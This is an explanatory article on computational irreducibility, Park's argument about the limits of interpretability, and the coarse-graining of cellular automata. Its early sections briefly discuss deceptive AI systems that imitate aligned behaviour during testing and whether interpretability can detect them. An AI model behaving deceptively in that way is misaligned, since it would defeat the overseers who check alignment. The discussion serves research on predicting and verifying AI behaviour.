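# Computational irreducibility and intentional models: whether the behaviour of humans and advanced AI systems can be predicted

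## The argument from irreducibility and the reply to it

A process is computationally irreducible when nobody can work out its later states appreciably faster than by running it step by step. The Earth's orbit, by contrast, allows a shortcut, which is a calculation that gives a later state with much less work than the process itself takes. An astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a million years without simulating every day in between. Since 2022, people working on artificial intelligence (AI) safety have disagreed about whether advanced AI systems allow shortcuts, and what follows if they do not. One side holds that the only way to find out what such a system will do is to run it. The other side answers that humans are at least as complicated, yet predict one another well enough every day.

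### The terms of the dispute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections with numerical weights. A training procedure, rather than a developer, sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs on a large body of examples are correct. Deep learning means training networks with many successive layers. These networks transform an input in stages into representations useful for tasks such as recognising objects in images. Barrett, Morcos and Macke note in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that researchers do not yet fully understand how the networks do this. Interpretability is the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Its best-known branch traces circuits, which are small groups of connected units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed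 in *Zoom In* that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in the weights by studying these connections.

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal. People are agents, and so are some programs. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "AI agent" for an AI that makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and interacts with its environment with little or no human oversight. An agent's intention is what it is trying to bring about, which may differ from what its actions cause. A nurse who picks up the wrong vial may cause the same death as a poisoner, but only the poisoner intends it. An AI system is aligned when it pursues what its developers and users intend it to pursue. The Singapore glossary defines alignment more broadly, covering intended behaviour as well as goals and values, and adds that current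 work tends to emphasise behaviour.

Good behaviour during a test is compatible with more than one intention, so researchers also want to examine a system's internal processes. The usual reasoning is that a sophisticated deceptive system could imitate aligned behaviour perfectly, but faking its internal processes seems much harder. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a later essay, restates this reasoning but rejects the conclusion that examining those processes would reliably reveal deception.

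In the dispute over irreducibility, "model" has its scientific meaning of a simplified description of something, rather than the engineering meaning of a trained network. A coarse-grained model drops most of a system's detail and predicts only large-scale facts, as a weather service may predict a wet winter without predicting any particular shower. An intentional model predicts an agent's behaviour from its goals, knowledge, habits and tendencies. For example, anyone who knows that a colleague wants to catch the six o'clock train, knows the timetable and hates to run can predict that she will leave the office in good time, without any information about her neurons, but can't predict what she will say on the way out. Any model may fail out of distribution, that is, in situations unlike those used to build or test it. A traffic model based on ordinary weekdays may be useless on the day a bridge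 closes.

### Park's argument

In November 2022 Peter Park published *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), an online essay against relying on interpretability to make advanced AI safe. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities at the human level or above, which he expected deep learning to produce. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

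1. Large deep-learning systems resemble biological systems, which are plausibly the best available class of comparison.
2. Biological systems, taken together with their environments, are computationally irreducible, and the causes of this are likely to operate in AGI-scale systems too.
3. The most efficient way to predict in detail what an irreducible agent will do is to run it in the exact environment in question. Data about its internals offer no shortcut.
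4. Coarse-grained models can carry over to new situations if they rest on decently correct first principles, but their predictions are limited in scope.
5. Therefore, examining the internals of an AGI is unlikely to yield the reliable predictions that a safety plan needs, at least in the time researchers will have.

To support the resemblance to biology, Park cited Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, and quoted his remark about machine learning (ML) that "the elegance of ML is the elegance of biology". Part of the support comes from Olah's *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning [rough note]* (2021), which opens with a warning that he might not stand by its content if he thought about it more. Biological neural networks are also substantially more complex than artificial ones, according to Barrett and colleagues. An analogy can be good enough to suggest research methods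 but too loose to show that both systems share a specific property such as irreducibility, which Park's argument requires.

The second premise comes from ecology. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, treat the changes in an ecosystem as a kind of computation, in which the system keeps updating its own state. They define prediction as using a model to forecast a future state, to a specified accuracy, before the system reaches it. A system is irreducible when no simplified model can bypass the intervening computations, so observers must let it evolve at its own pace. They distinguish this from chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially, because an irreducible system can be unpredictable even when the starting state and the rules are known exactly. They also distinguish how well scientists can predict with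 the models they have from how well the best possible model could predict. Better data and equations improve scientists' predictions, but if Beckage, Gross and Kauffman are right, irreducibility limits even the best possible model.

They give three reasons for thinking that many ecosystems are irreducible:

- It is hard to state in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species. When the climate moves into conditions that no living species has met, there are no observations from which to choose the relevant features.
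- Ecological communities are complex. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of species, and an interaction can change in strength or even in sign as species come and go, so that one disturbance cascades through the rest.
- Living things create new possibilities for other living things. Trees opened niches for plants that grow on trees and for animals that live in them, and those niches had not existed before. Beckage and colleagues call this moving into the "adjacent possible".

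These reasons are sensible, but they are not a proof. The paper uses the verbs "argue", "suggest" and "assert", and its evidence is largely that ecologists have so far failed at certain predictions, such as which introduced species will become invasive. We would expect the same failures if the models were merely poor, and the paper lists distinguishing irreducibility from poor models among the open challenges.

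Park then extended the conclusion to genomes and to brains in their environments by what he called an analogous argument, and said that the same three factors seem likely to apply to AGI. He did not work out the argument for AGI, but it would presumably be that nobody can list beforehand which features of the world will matter to a widely used AI agent, that the agent has an enormous number of interacting parts, and that its actions create situations that did not exist when its developers tested it. The first and third of these factors concern the world at least as much as the network. Park's irreducible system is the whole agent-environment loop, in which the agent acts, the environment changes and the agent responds to the change. This is why his third premise requires the *exact* environment. On his view, a person with complete knowledge of a network's internals still could not predict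 the agent's behaviour without equally complete knowledge of where it was going to operate.

The fourth premise leaves some room for prediction. Park's favourite example is Fisher's principle in evolutionary biology, which predicts, without knowledge of any particular animal's genes, that most sexually reproducing species will have about as many male as female offspring. But such precise results are rare, he said, and each covers only one of countless traits. More often a coarse-grained model predicts only the direction of an effect, such as that voter turnout should rise in a national crisis, and not its size. He therefore recommended safety plans simple enough for coarse-grained reasoning, such as limiting the actions open to an AI system, with help from game theory.

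Park offered the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt at a causally accurate model of the brain, as a cautionary example. He blamed irreducibility for its failure, but the criticism he quoted does not support that. Peter Dayan, a neuroscientist at University College London, called the plan for a larger simulation "radically premature", and the press report that Park cited described a quarrel over the sidelining of scientists who study thought and behaviour. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to find an outcome when the rules are already known, and the brain modellers did not know the rules. Park's argument confuses not knowing the rules with having no shortcut for computing their outcome. He concluded that a detailed causal understanding of a large network might be achievable given enough time and computing power, but time may only help researchers discover the mechanism,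 since it cannot create a shortcut if the mechanism is irreducible.

### The reply, and Park's restatement

In the comments on *The limited upside of interpretability*, a reader whom Park addressed as Beth objected that the argument "proves much too much". An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. Beth took "computationally irreducible" to mean that no simplified model of a system makes useful predictions. She said that people are not irreducible in that sense, because we can make many very useful predictions about them by assuming they have certain goals, habits, tendencies and knowledge. She added that knowing a person's intentions or goals is especially useful for the kind of prediction needed to check whether an AI is aligned.

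The objection is difficult for Park because he counted brains among the irreducible systems. If people can be irreducible and still have useful simplified models, then AI systems may have such models too, and calling them irreducible does little to settle whether they can be predicted. If irreducibility rules out such models, then people are not irreducible, and Park loses much of his reason for thinking that networks are, because he inferred their irreducibility from that of living things. Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues (2012), on whom Park relies, rank human social systems in *More complex complexity* as harder to predict than physical or other biological systems. That ranking is for societies, and it rests on a contestable appeal to consciousness and free will. Still, if people are among the hardest systems to predict, everyday success in predicting them shows that a good deal of prediction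 is possible despite irreducibility.

Beth's reply shows that irreducibility alone does not rule out an intentional model, but not that such a model fits an AI system as well as it fits a person. People have an advantage in predicting each other because they are built alike and the circumstances are mostly familiar.

She also conceded that it is difficult to identify a person's intentions just from access to the brain, but she did not understand Park to be arguing this. Park replied that he agreed with everything she had said, and that this difficulty was the main point he had wanted to make. He restated his position that anyone who wants to predict how an irreducible agent will interact with a complex environment has two realistic options. They can run the agent in an exact copy of the environment or, if the environment is unknown, build a simplified model on first principles that are likely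 to hold there too and accept that its predictions will be limited in scope. He said that researchers who try to read intent from internal data are worse placed, because nothing guarantees that their assumptions will hold in the unknown environment.

Park concedes less than he seems to when he grants that goals predict behaviour, since the essay allowed for coarse-grained models from the start. But after this concession, the general claim about irreducible systems is no longer enough to support his conclusion. He needs the narrower claim that intentions are hard to find from the inside.

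Elsewhere in the thread, Park argued for that narrower claim. Evolution selects for the spread of an animal's genes, but it produced a drive for sex, which people can satisfy without reproducing if they use birth control. Scientists learned this almost entirely by observing behaviour, and which genes produce the drive and how they interact remain poorly understood. Park guessed that deceptive intent in a network is likewise a simple fact at the level of behaviour but hopelessly scattered at the level of internal data. The example supports his view that, in biology, understanding came first from behaviour. It is weaker as a forecast for networks, because researchers can read and alter their internals far more easily than a genome or a brain.

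Another commenter objected that Park's restatement applied two very different standards. Park had asked that the first principles behind a simplified model be "likely to be valid" in a new environment, but he faulted models of internal data because their assumptions were not "guaranteed to be valid". The commenter wrote that hardly anyone expects guarantees out of distribution, and that no science apart from fundamental physics supplies them. Every other science uses coarse-grained models, which carry over rather badly in ecology and rather well in chemistry. Interpretability might end up like ecology, because networks are very complicated, or like chemistry, because experiments on networks are very reproducible, and the commenter doubted that anyone could tell in advance. The objection is a good one. If both kinds of model only have to be likely to be valid, then which kind will generalise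 better is an empirical question. Park may be right about the answer, but irreducibility does not show that he is.

The same commenter complained that the notion of irreducibility treats how hard a system is to predict, which is a matter of degree, as a yes-or-no property. Some of the technical literature supports this, including work that Park used. Beckage and colleagues say that some systems are more irreducible than others, and that prediction remains possible with some loss of information. The philosopher of science Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues that irreducibility makes prediction impossible only by the maximum standard of precision. An alignment check does not need that standard, because someone who wants to know whether an AI system will try to deceive its users does not need to know the exact wording of the lie.

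The exchange mixes together three questions that can have different answers:

- **Are the systems irreducible?** Park thinks that AGI-scale networks in their environments plausibly are. His case is an analogy with ecosystems, whose own irreducibility ecologists have argued for and not proved.
- **Does irreducibility rule out useful simplified models?** Park and Beth agree that it does not. They differ over how much such models can tell anyone about an AI system in circumstances that nobody has tested.
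- **Can anyone identify an AI system's intentions?** A "no" here would damage the prospects for checking alignment even if every network were perfectly reducible, and a "yes" would go a long way even if none were. Park and Beth both think it hard to read a person's intentions from the brain. Whether it is as hard with a network, and whether behaviour gives them away more readily, depends on evidence that the idea of irreducibility does not supply.

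## What computational irreducibility means and what has been proved

The idea of computational irreducibility comes from the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who developed it in the early 1980s from his work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change colour together, step by step, according to one fixed rule. In the simplest ones, the elementary automata, the cells form a single endless row and each cell is either white (0) or black (1). A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is just a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 such lists. Each rule takes its name from its eight outcomes, read as a binary number:

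| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell, rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One way to run rule 30 is to start with one black cell in a white row, look up each cell's neighbourhood in the table and write the new colours in a second row underneath. MathWorld, an online encyclopedia of mathematics, gives the first five rows as 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001.

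### A shortcut for rule 90, and none known for rule 30

Rule 90 makes a cell black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This operation is the exclusive-or, and any value combined with itself under it gives 0. After two steps, a cell is the exclusive-or of the starting cells at positions −2, 0, 0 and 2 relative to it. The cell at position 0 appears twice and cancels, so the cells at −2 and 2 are enough to jump two steps at once. In the same way, two jumps of two steps make one jump of four, two jumps of four make one of eight, and so on. After 1,024 steps, a cell is the exclusive-or of the starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right. Running the rule step by step requires filling in a triangle of 1,048,576 cells to get this answer, while the shortcut takes one operation. Jumps can also be combined, so 1,027 steps are a jump of 1,024, a jump of two and a jump of one.

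In rule 30, if the three old cells are p, q and r, the new cell is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. Without the product qr this would be rule 150, which has a shortcut much like rule 90's. The product prevents the cancellation that makes that shortcut possible. Wolfram reported in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019) that the formulas for cells seem only to get longer at later steps. He offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the column of cells directly below the starting cell. One is whether finding the nth cell of that column takes work at least proportional to n. He had looked for a quicker method using statistical tests and neural networks and had found none.

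That is some evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut, but a complicated-looking pattern can have one. Wolfram gives the example of the successive powers of 3 written in base 6. A cellular automaton produces each row of digits from the row before, and the pattern looks complex, but repeated squaring (3², 3⁴, 3⁸ and so on) makes it possible to compute 3ⁿ in about log n multiplications instead of n.

### Wolfram's conjecture and a formal definition

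In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) conjectured that physical systems normally have no shortcuts for predicting their behaviour. He argued that a shortcut needs a calculation more sophisticated than any the system can do. Some systems are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation, given suitable input and unlimited time and memory. No computer is more capable than a universal one, so he concluded that people can find out what a universal system will do only by simulating it or watching it. He expected many chaotic systems that are not universal to be irreducible too.

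The argument's weak step is inferring "nothing is faster" from "nothing is more capable". A universal computer running a wasteful program, such as one that adds 1 a million times, finishes later than an identical computer that adds a million once.

The conjecture also needed an exact definition, and Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) tried to supply one in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. Informally, an automaton is usually called irreducible if the only way to find its nth state is to compute the n − 1 states before it. Taken literally, this is too strict, because a program can avoid those states without saving any work. For example, rule 135 is rule 30 with black and white swapped. To find a later row of rule 30, a program could swap the colours of the starting row, run rule 135, and swap the colours back at the end. It would never write down rule 30's intermediate rows, but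 it would take at least as many steps as running rule 30 directly.

Zwirn and Delahaye therefore count a computation as following the automaton's path if it stays close to it. They work with Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. Their definition has three parts:

1. An enumerating machine for an automaton takes a number n and writes out every row up to the nth, in order. It is efficient if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor.
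2. An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out a series of intermediate results, one for each row. A single fixed program must be able to turn each result into the matching row in a time that is negligible beside the efficient machine's average time per row. If the efficient machine takes T(n) steps, the conversion may take only o(T(n)/n), a vanishing fraction of that average.
3. The automaton is irreducible if every machine that computes the nth row, for every n, is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

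From this they prove that no machine can compute the rows of an irreducible automaton faster than an efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. Any machine that computes the rows is by definition an approximation, so running the conversion program on each of its intermediate results turns it into an enumerating machine. The n conversions together take negligible time, so the new machine is about as fast as the original. The original therefore cannot be much faster than the efficient enumerating machine.

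Zwirn revised the definition in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) after a colleague gave a counterexample. He let each conversion take as long as the average step, because writing out a row can take that long. He also distinguished strongly irreducible functions, in which every value requires the whole path, from irreducible ones, in which infinitely many values do. The weaker notion includes, for example, a process that is trivial at every even step and hard at every odd one.

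### What the proofs establish

The main mathematical support for irreducibility is the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result showing that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Let f(n) be a time limit for inputs of size n, and let g(n) be any function that grows faster than log n. Then there are problems that a machine can solve in f(n) × g(n) steps but that no machine can solve in any constant multiple of f(n) steps. For example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps.

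The proof constructs a program that takes the description of another program, simulates that program on that same description up to the time limit, and gives the opposite answer. No program that keeps to the limit can match it on every input, because the two differ when the input is that program's own description. The extra factor g(n) allows time for the simulation.

Zwirn and Delahaye derive from the hierarchy theorem that a universal Turing machine cannot be sped up by more than a factor of order log² n, where n is the number of steps. A universal machine can run any other machine's program with a slowdown of only about log n, so speeding it up by much more than log² n would speed up every program, including those for problems that the theorem shows cannot be solved that much faster. For a billion steps the limit is a factor of about 900, ignoring constants, whereas rule 90's shortcut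 replaces about 10¹⁸ cell updates over a similar number of steps.

This corollary rules out a method that would greatly speed up every program, but any particular program may still have an excellent shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore leave open the problem of proving that specific systems are irreducible. Their candidates include rule 30, rule 110, the factorials, the nth prime number and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 look like a poor choice, since Zwirn's later paper notes that a machine can compute 3ⁿ without computing every lower power, and the same is true of 2ⁿ. Wolfram explains that proofs are hard to find because they must rule out every possible fast program, and almost all known lower bounds are weak, such as the bound of about log n steps for reading the digits of n.

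Researchers disagree about whether rule 110 has been proved irreducible. Matthew Cook proved that it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, infer that it is "therefore" irreducible and call it the only elementary automaton they know to have been proved so. Zwirn and Delahaye cite Cook's proof but list rule 110 only as a candidate, and Zwirn still described the problem as open in 2013.

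The two pairs mean different things by "irreducible". Universality concerns all possible starting rows taken together. Some of them make rule 110 carry out computations that have no large shortcut, so no single method can greatly speed up its prediction from every start. The strength of this limit depends on how much extra time rule 110 takes to imitate other computers. Zwirn and Delahaye ask instead about the rows that follow from one given start, usually a single black cell, and universality does not settle whether those rows have a shortcut. Under rule 110 an all-white row stays white forever, so even a universal automaton is trivial to predict from some starts. Wolfram wrote in 2019 that universality implies nothing about a particular starting condition, or about how long a particular result takes to compute. Zwirn and Delahaye's caution is therefore justified, and the inference that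 Wolfram drew in 1985, which Israeli and Goldenfeld repeat, needs further argument.

*Fast Simulation of Cellular Automata by Self-Composition* (Natal and Al-saadi, 2025) gives a small speed-up for every one-dimensional, two-colour automaton, including rule 30. The method works out beforehand what k steps of the rule do to every block of 2k + 1 cells, and stores the results in a table so that the simulation can advance k steps at once. The table grows exponentially with k, so the best k is only about log n, and the time needed to compute the nth row falls from order n² to order n²/log n. In practice, ordinary optimised code was still several times faster for any reasonable number of steps. Natal and Al-saadi estimate that a 27-step table, which would fill 4.5 petabytes, would overtake it after about 60 years.

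Natal and Al-saadi count each memory look-up as one operation, however large the memory. Turing machines cannot look up arbitrary memory locations in one step, so the result does not refute the conjecture about rule 30 in Zwirn and Delahaye's terms. But it shows that whether a computation meets a standard as strict as "no faster, except by a constant factor" can depend on the choice of idealised computer. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye note that checking whether a word of n letters is a palindrome takes order n² steps on a Turing machine with one tape and order n on a machine with two.

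### Other kinds of unpredictability

Beckage and colleagues' distinction between irreducibility and chaos also applies to systems such as rule 90, where errors about the starting row spread even though there is a shortcut. Changing one cell of that row changes the cells 1,024 places away on both sides after 1,024 steps, but an observer who knows the row exactly can still use the shortcut.

A random appearance also does not mean that every step is necessary. The digits of π look random, and until the 1990s mathematicians assumed that nobody could find the nth digit without finding all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered a method that skips the earlier digits, although the computation it requires still grows at least in proportion to n.

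A question is undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. In the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton devised by the mathematician John Conway, it is undecidable whether a starting pattern will survive for ever. The pattern's state after 1,000 steps is decidable, because running it for 1,000 steps gives the answer. Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to answer finite questions like this one.

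The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string prints it. A typical record of a million coin tosses is incompressible but takes little time to print. The millionth row of rule 30 has a very short description ("run rule 30 for a million steps from one black cell") but may take a great deal of work to produce. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, conflates incompressibility with irreducibility by requiring the Kolmogorov complexity of an irreducible process's output, given its input, to be about as large as its running time. No deterministic program with an ever-growing running time can meet this condition, because the program itself is a fixed-length description of how to get the output from the input.

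Charles Bennett's logical depth comes closer to irreducibility. It is roughly the time a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest description. Zwirn and Delahaye considered using it to define irreducibility but decided against it, because depth is a property of a single string, while irreducibility depends on how the terms of a whole sequence are related. For example, the colour of rule 30's central cell at step n is a single 0 or 1, which cannot be deep, but there may still be no quick method that gives the right colour for every n.

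### Exact states, unlimited time and degrees of irreducibility

Zwirn and Delahaye's definition concerns exact states over unlimited time. It covers only methods that work for every n, because for any single n the fastest program just prints the stored answer. Constant factors don't matter, so a computer that ran an irreducible process a million times faster than it runs in nature would not count as a shortcut, even though its user would learn the outcome well in advance. Because the states must be exact, a method that got one cell wrong in each row would not count as computing the row.

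A graded measure of irreducibility would state how large a speed-up is available, for which question about the system and at what accuracy. Rule 30 shows how widely the answers can vary within one system:

- For the whole nth row, exactly, Natal and Al-saadi's speed-up is of order log n.
- The cells near the right-hand edge are much easier. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* includes a calculation of the outermost 121 diagonals that are not entirely white, down to row 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion.
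- For an individual cell in the central column, Wolfram knew of no method that takes less work than an amount proportional to n.
- For the proportion of black cells in that column, a guess of one half is excellent. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black, so the guess is wrong by 0.0025 percentage points. Wolfram's prize questions include whether the proportion really tends to one half.

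Even if someone proved that rule 30 is irreducible, we would learn little about whether its large-scale behaviour can be predicted. Israeli and Goldenfeld believed that rule 110 is irreducible, yet they found large-scale descriptions of it that are easy to predict.

### Irreducibility and free will

Wolfram also used computational irreducibility to explain why people seem to have free will. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he writes that the parts of the brain presumably follow definite laws, but he "strongly" suspects that their overall behaviour is an irreducible computation, so nobody can find laws that give the outcome. Krumm and Müller quote this passage in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021). On this view, people appear free because there is no quicker way to learn what they will decide than to let them decide. On another page of the book, available online at Wolfram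 Science, he also suspects that the same reasoning applies to trains of thought. Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will may appear free without being free.

The physicist Seth Lloyd supports his version, which Krumm and Müller also describe, with a theorem. He models decision-makers as Turing machines with a time limit. He then uses the same kind of argument as in the time hierarchy theorem to show that any general method for predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than the decisions themselves. This doesn't establish that any particular person is hard to predict. Lloyd grants that a predictor may always be right about some decision-makers and may sometimes be right about all of them.

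Krumm and Müller think what matters is whether a computer could correctly predict a person's decision without reproducing the thoughts and feelings behind it, not how fast it could do so. They imagine a cook who chooses his breakfast partly from memories of his late wife, and a computer in a locked safe that simulates him and his apartment in full detail. It would be odd if his freedom depended on whether the computer finished before or after breakfast. They conjecture that most processes cannot be predicted without being reproduced in this way, however long the computer takes, and that a decision-maker for which this is true is in a meaningful sense the source of its own decisions. They tried several ways of making the conjecture precise but did not settle it.

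## Predicting the large-scale behaviour of an irreducible system

An irreducible system has no shortcut to its exact later states, but a simplified model may still predict some of its features. Some descriptions of irreducibility blur this distinction. Beckage and colleagues write that a simplified model able to predict an irreducible system's future state "does not exist". Later they show a simple automaton that predicts some features of a more complicated one, and they add that irreducibility does not make modelling useless. Their example comes from Israeli and Goldenfeld, who tried to find a coarse-grained model for each of the 256 elementary automata.

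### How to coarse-grain an automaton

The method looks for a new automaton, B, that reproduces the large-scale behaviour of the original automaton, A:

1. Divide the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a projection P, which is a table that replaces each possible block with a single coarse symbol. Different blocks can share a symbol, so the projection loses information.
3. Run A for N steps on every possible group of three neighbouring blocks, and record what the middle block becomes. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the middle block can't depend on anything further away.
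4. Check that any two groups that look the same after projection also give middle blocks that look the same after projection. If they do, the results are the rule table for B. If they don't, try another projection or block size.

The requirement is that, for every starting row x,

P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x)),

where Aᴺ means N steps of A. Running the original and then coarsening the result must give the same row as coarsening first and then running B for one step. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute. Because the match is exact, it also holds after any number of repetitions: P(Aᵗᴺ(x)) = Bᵗ(P(x)). Someone who only wants the coarse answer can therefore discard the original row and run B.

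Nobody has a method for choosing the projection P. With two coarse symbols, there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 possible projections, excluding the two that give every block the same symbol. That makes 254 for blocks of three, 65,534 for blocks of four and more than four billion for blocks of five.

### Rule 146 by hand

Rule 146 produces complicated, random-looking patterns. Under rule 128, a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black:

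| Left, centre and right cell | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell, rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New centre cell, rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and counted a block as 1 only if all three cells were 1. To check their result, we need to know when rule 146 turns a middle block into 111 in three steps.

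Nine adjacent 1s become seven after one step, five after two and three after three. Working backwards shows that no other nine cells produce three adjacent 1s after three steps. Three adjacent 1s come from five cells, which contain three overlapping neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood must be 111, 100 or 001. If one of them is 111, those beside it must overlap it in two 1s, so they are 111 as well. If the leftmost is 001, the next would have to begin with 01, and none of the three allowed neighbourhoods does. If the leftmost is 100, the next must be 001, which again cannot be followed by any of the three. So three adjacent 1s can come only from five adjacent 1s. By the same reasoning, five can come only from seven, and seven only from nine.

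A coarse cell is therefore 1 exactly when it and its two neighbours were 1, which is rule 128. Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black after t steps only if the 2t + 1 cells centred on it were all black at the start. We can tell whether a block of rule 146 will be solid black after 300 steps by looking for a white cell among the 603 starting cells centred on it. Running rule 146 to get the same answer takes 90,600 cell updates.

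The coarse model predicts only how fast solid black regions shrink and that no new ones of three or more cells form. The complicated pattern between them all counts as 0. In a random starting row, nine given cells have a 1 in 512 chance of all being black, so the model is almost entirely white after one coarse step.

Still, the example shows that a model can leave out details that strongly affect the system's behaviour. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), a longer follow-up by Israeli and Goldenfeld, distinguishes irrelevant details, whose effects soon die out, from relevant ones, whose effects last. Replacing one mixed block with another in rule 146's starting row can cause differences that spread without limit, but none of them changes which blocks become solid black. The paper compares this to a chaotic system that settles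 into one of two patterns of motion. A model may correctly predict which pattern the system will follow without predicting its path within that pattern.

The follow-up also includes a more informative example, rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car, which moves right if the next cell is empty. Replacing each pair of cells with the number of cars in it gives a three-symbol automaton that tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not the position of each car.

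### How much the automata show

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions of them made by swapping left and right or black and white. Song and Grochow (2020) devised a faster search in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* and looked for every coarse-graining of one elementary rule by another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 rules. Nobody knows how to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size.

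An automaton that has not been coarse-grained is not necessarily irreducible. Rule 154 has not been, but Israeli and Goldenfeld put it in the class of automata whose long-run behaviour is periodic or nested and easy to work out. Some large-scale predictions may also be possible when coarse-graining fails, because the method requires an exact match from every starting row. Rule 30 has no known coarse-graining, for example, yet its central column is very close to half black. Statistical predictions like this are often available when exact ones are not. Beckage and colleagues ran a three-colour automaton for 100 steps from 100,000 random starting rows and plotted how often each row total occurred. The plot gives the odds of each total for a new random start, but it does not predict individual cells.

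The figure of 240 also makes the result look stronger than it is, because it includes any coarse-graining that loses some information and keeps more than one symbol. Rule 110, which is universal, has two kinds of coarse-graining. In one, the block 01010 becomes 1 and every other block becomes 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the coarse row is all 0s after the start, and the coarse model predicts only that this block will not appear. Song and Grochow point out that reducing any rule to rule 0 amounts to finding a block that never occurs. In the other kind, the coarse model is nearly as complicated as rule 110 itself. It needs 63 symbols for the 64 possible blocks of six cells, and even with blocks of twelve, Israeli and Goldenfeld could eliminate only 1,131 of 4,096 symbols.

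The physicist Didier Sornette relies on this case in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) without mentioning that it is trivial. He argues that irreducibility does not hamper physics, because physicists ask only for coarse-grained answers, and he extends this to all natural and social sciences with empirical foundations. He rightly remarks that people want to foresee the major turning points in health, love and work, not when they will visit a shop. But wanting a coarse answer does not make it easy to get, and it may be much easier to predict when someone will go shopping than whom they will marry.

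Rule 146 is a better example than rule 110, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld therefore construct an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128. If rule 110 is irreducible, so is the combination, yet anyone who ignores the letters can easily predict the digits. This example refutes the general claim that an irreducible system has no useful simplified model, but it is artificial because the letters and digits never affect each other.

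Albert and Culik's 14-colour universal automaton is a less artificial case. Their design leaves part of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks by having the cell keep its colour. The completed automaton has a four-colour coarse-graining in which nothing changes. This coarse-graining correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure but leaves out everything more complicated.

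They also suspected that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale. For blocks of seven cells, the table giving the next state of a block has about two million entries, all determined by the eight entries of the original rule. The table is therefore full of regularities, which might make a working projection easier to find. To test this, they generated random rule tables with varying amounts of regularity and found that the share with a two-symbol coarse-graining approached 100% as the tables became more regular. The pattern held when they excluded trivial cases by requiring each coarse symbol to stand for half of the original ones. These numerical results support their suspicion but don't prove it. Even if they are right, an automaton's coarse-graining may not predict anything that people want to know.

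### When averaging works

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without following any molecule. They can do this because the gas has very many similar, thoroughly mixed molecules, whose individual deviations mostly cancel. Deviations also cancel in coin tosses, where the share of heads typically differs from one half by about five percentage points in 100 tosses, but by only 0.05 points in a million. This depends on the tosses being independent. If each toss tended to match the one before it, the share of heads in a million tosses could vary as much as it would in far fewer independent tosses.

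Beckage and colleagues say a forest is somewhat like a gas. Ecologists can predict its overall mix of species approximately, even though they may be unable to say which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy. But Beckage and colleagues doubt that the comparison holds for most ecosystems, which they call "small-to-middle-number systems". These have too many parts for anyone to follow each one, but local interactions, such as a seedling's competition with the trees around it, matter too much for averages to be reliable. When a commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* hoped for a theory of neural networks modelled on the physics of gases, Park replied that he expected networks to be middle-number systems too.

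Only some measures of a landscape change predictably as ecologists zoom out, and Beckage and colleagues doubt that a general theory could be used to identify them in advance. They also warn that coarse-graining may be less useful in biology than in physics, because living things keep creating new possibilities that a model would have to cover.

### Directions of change and exact predictions

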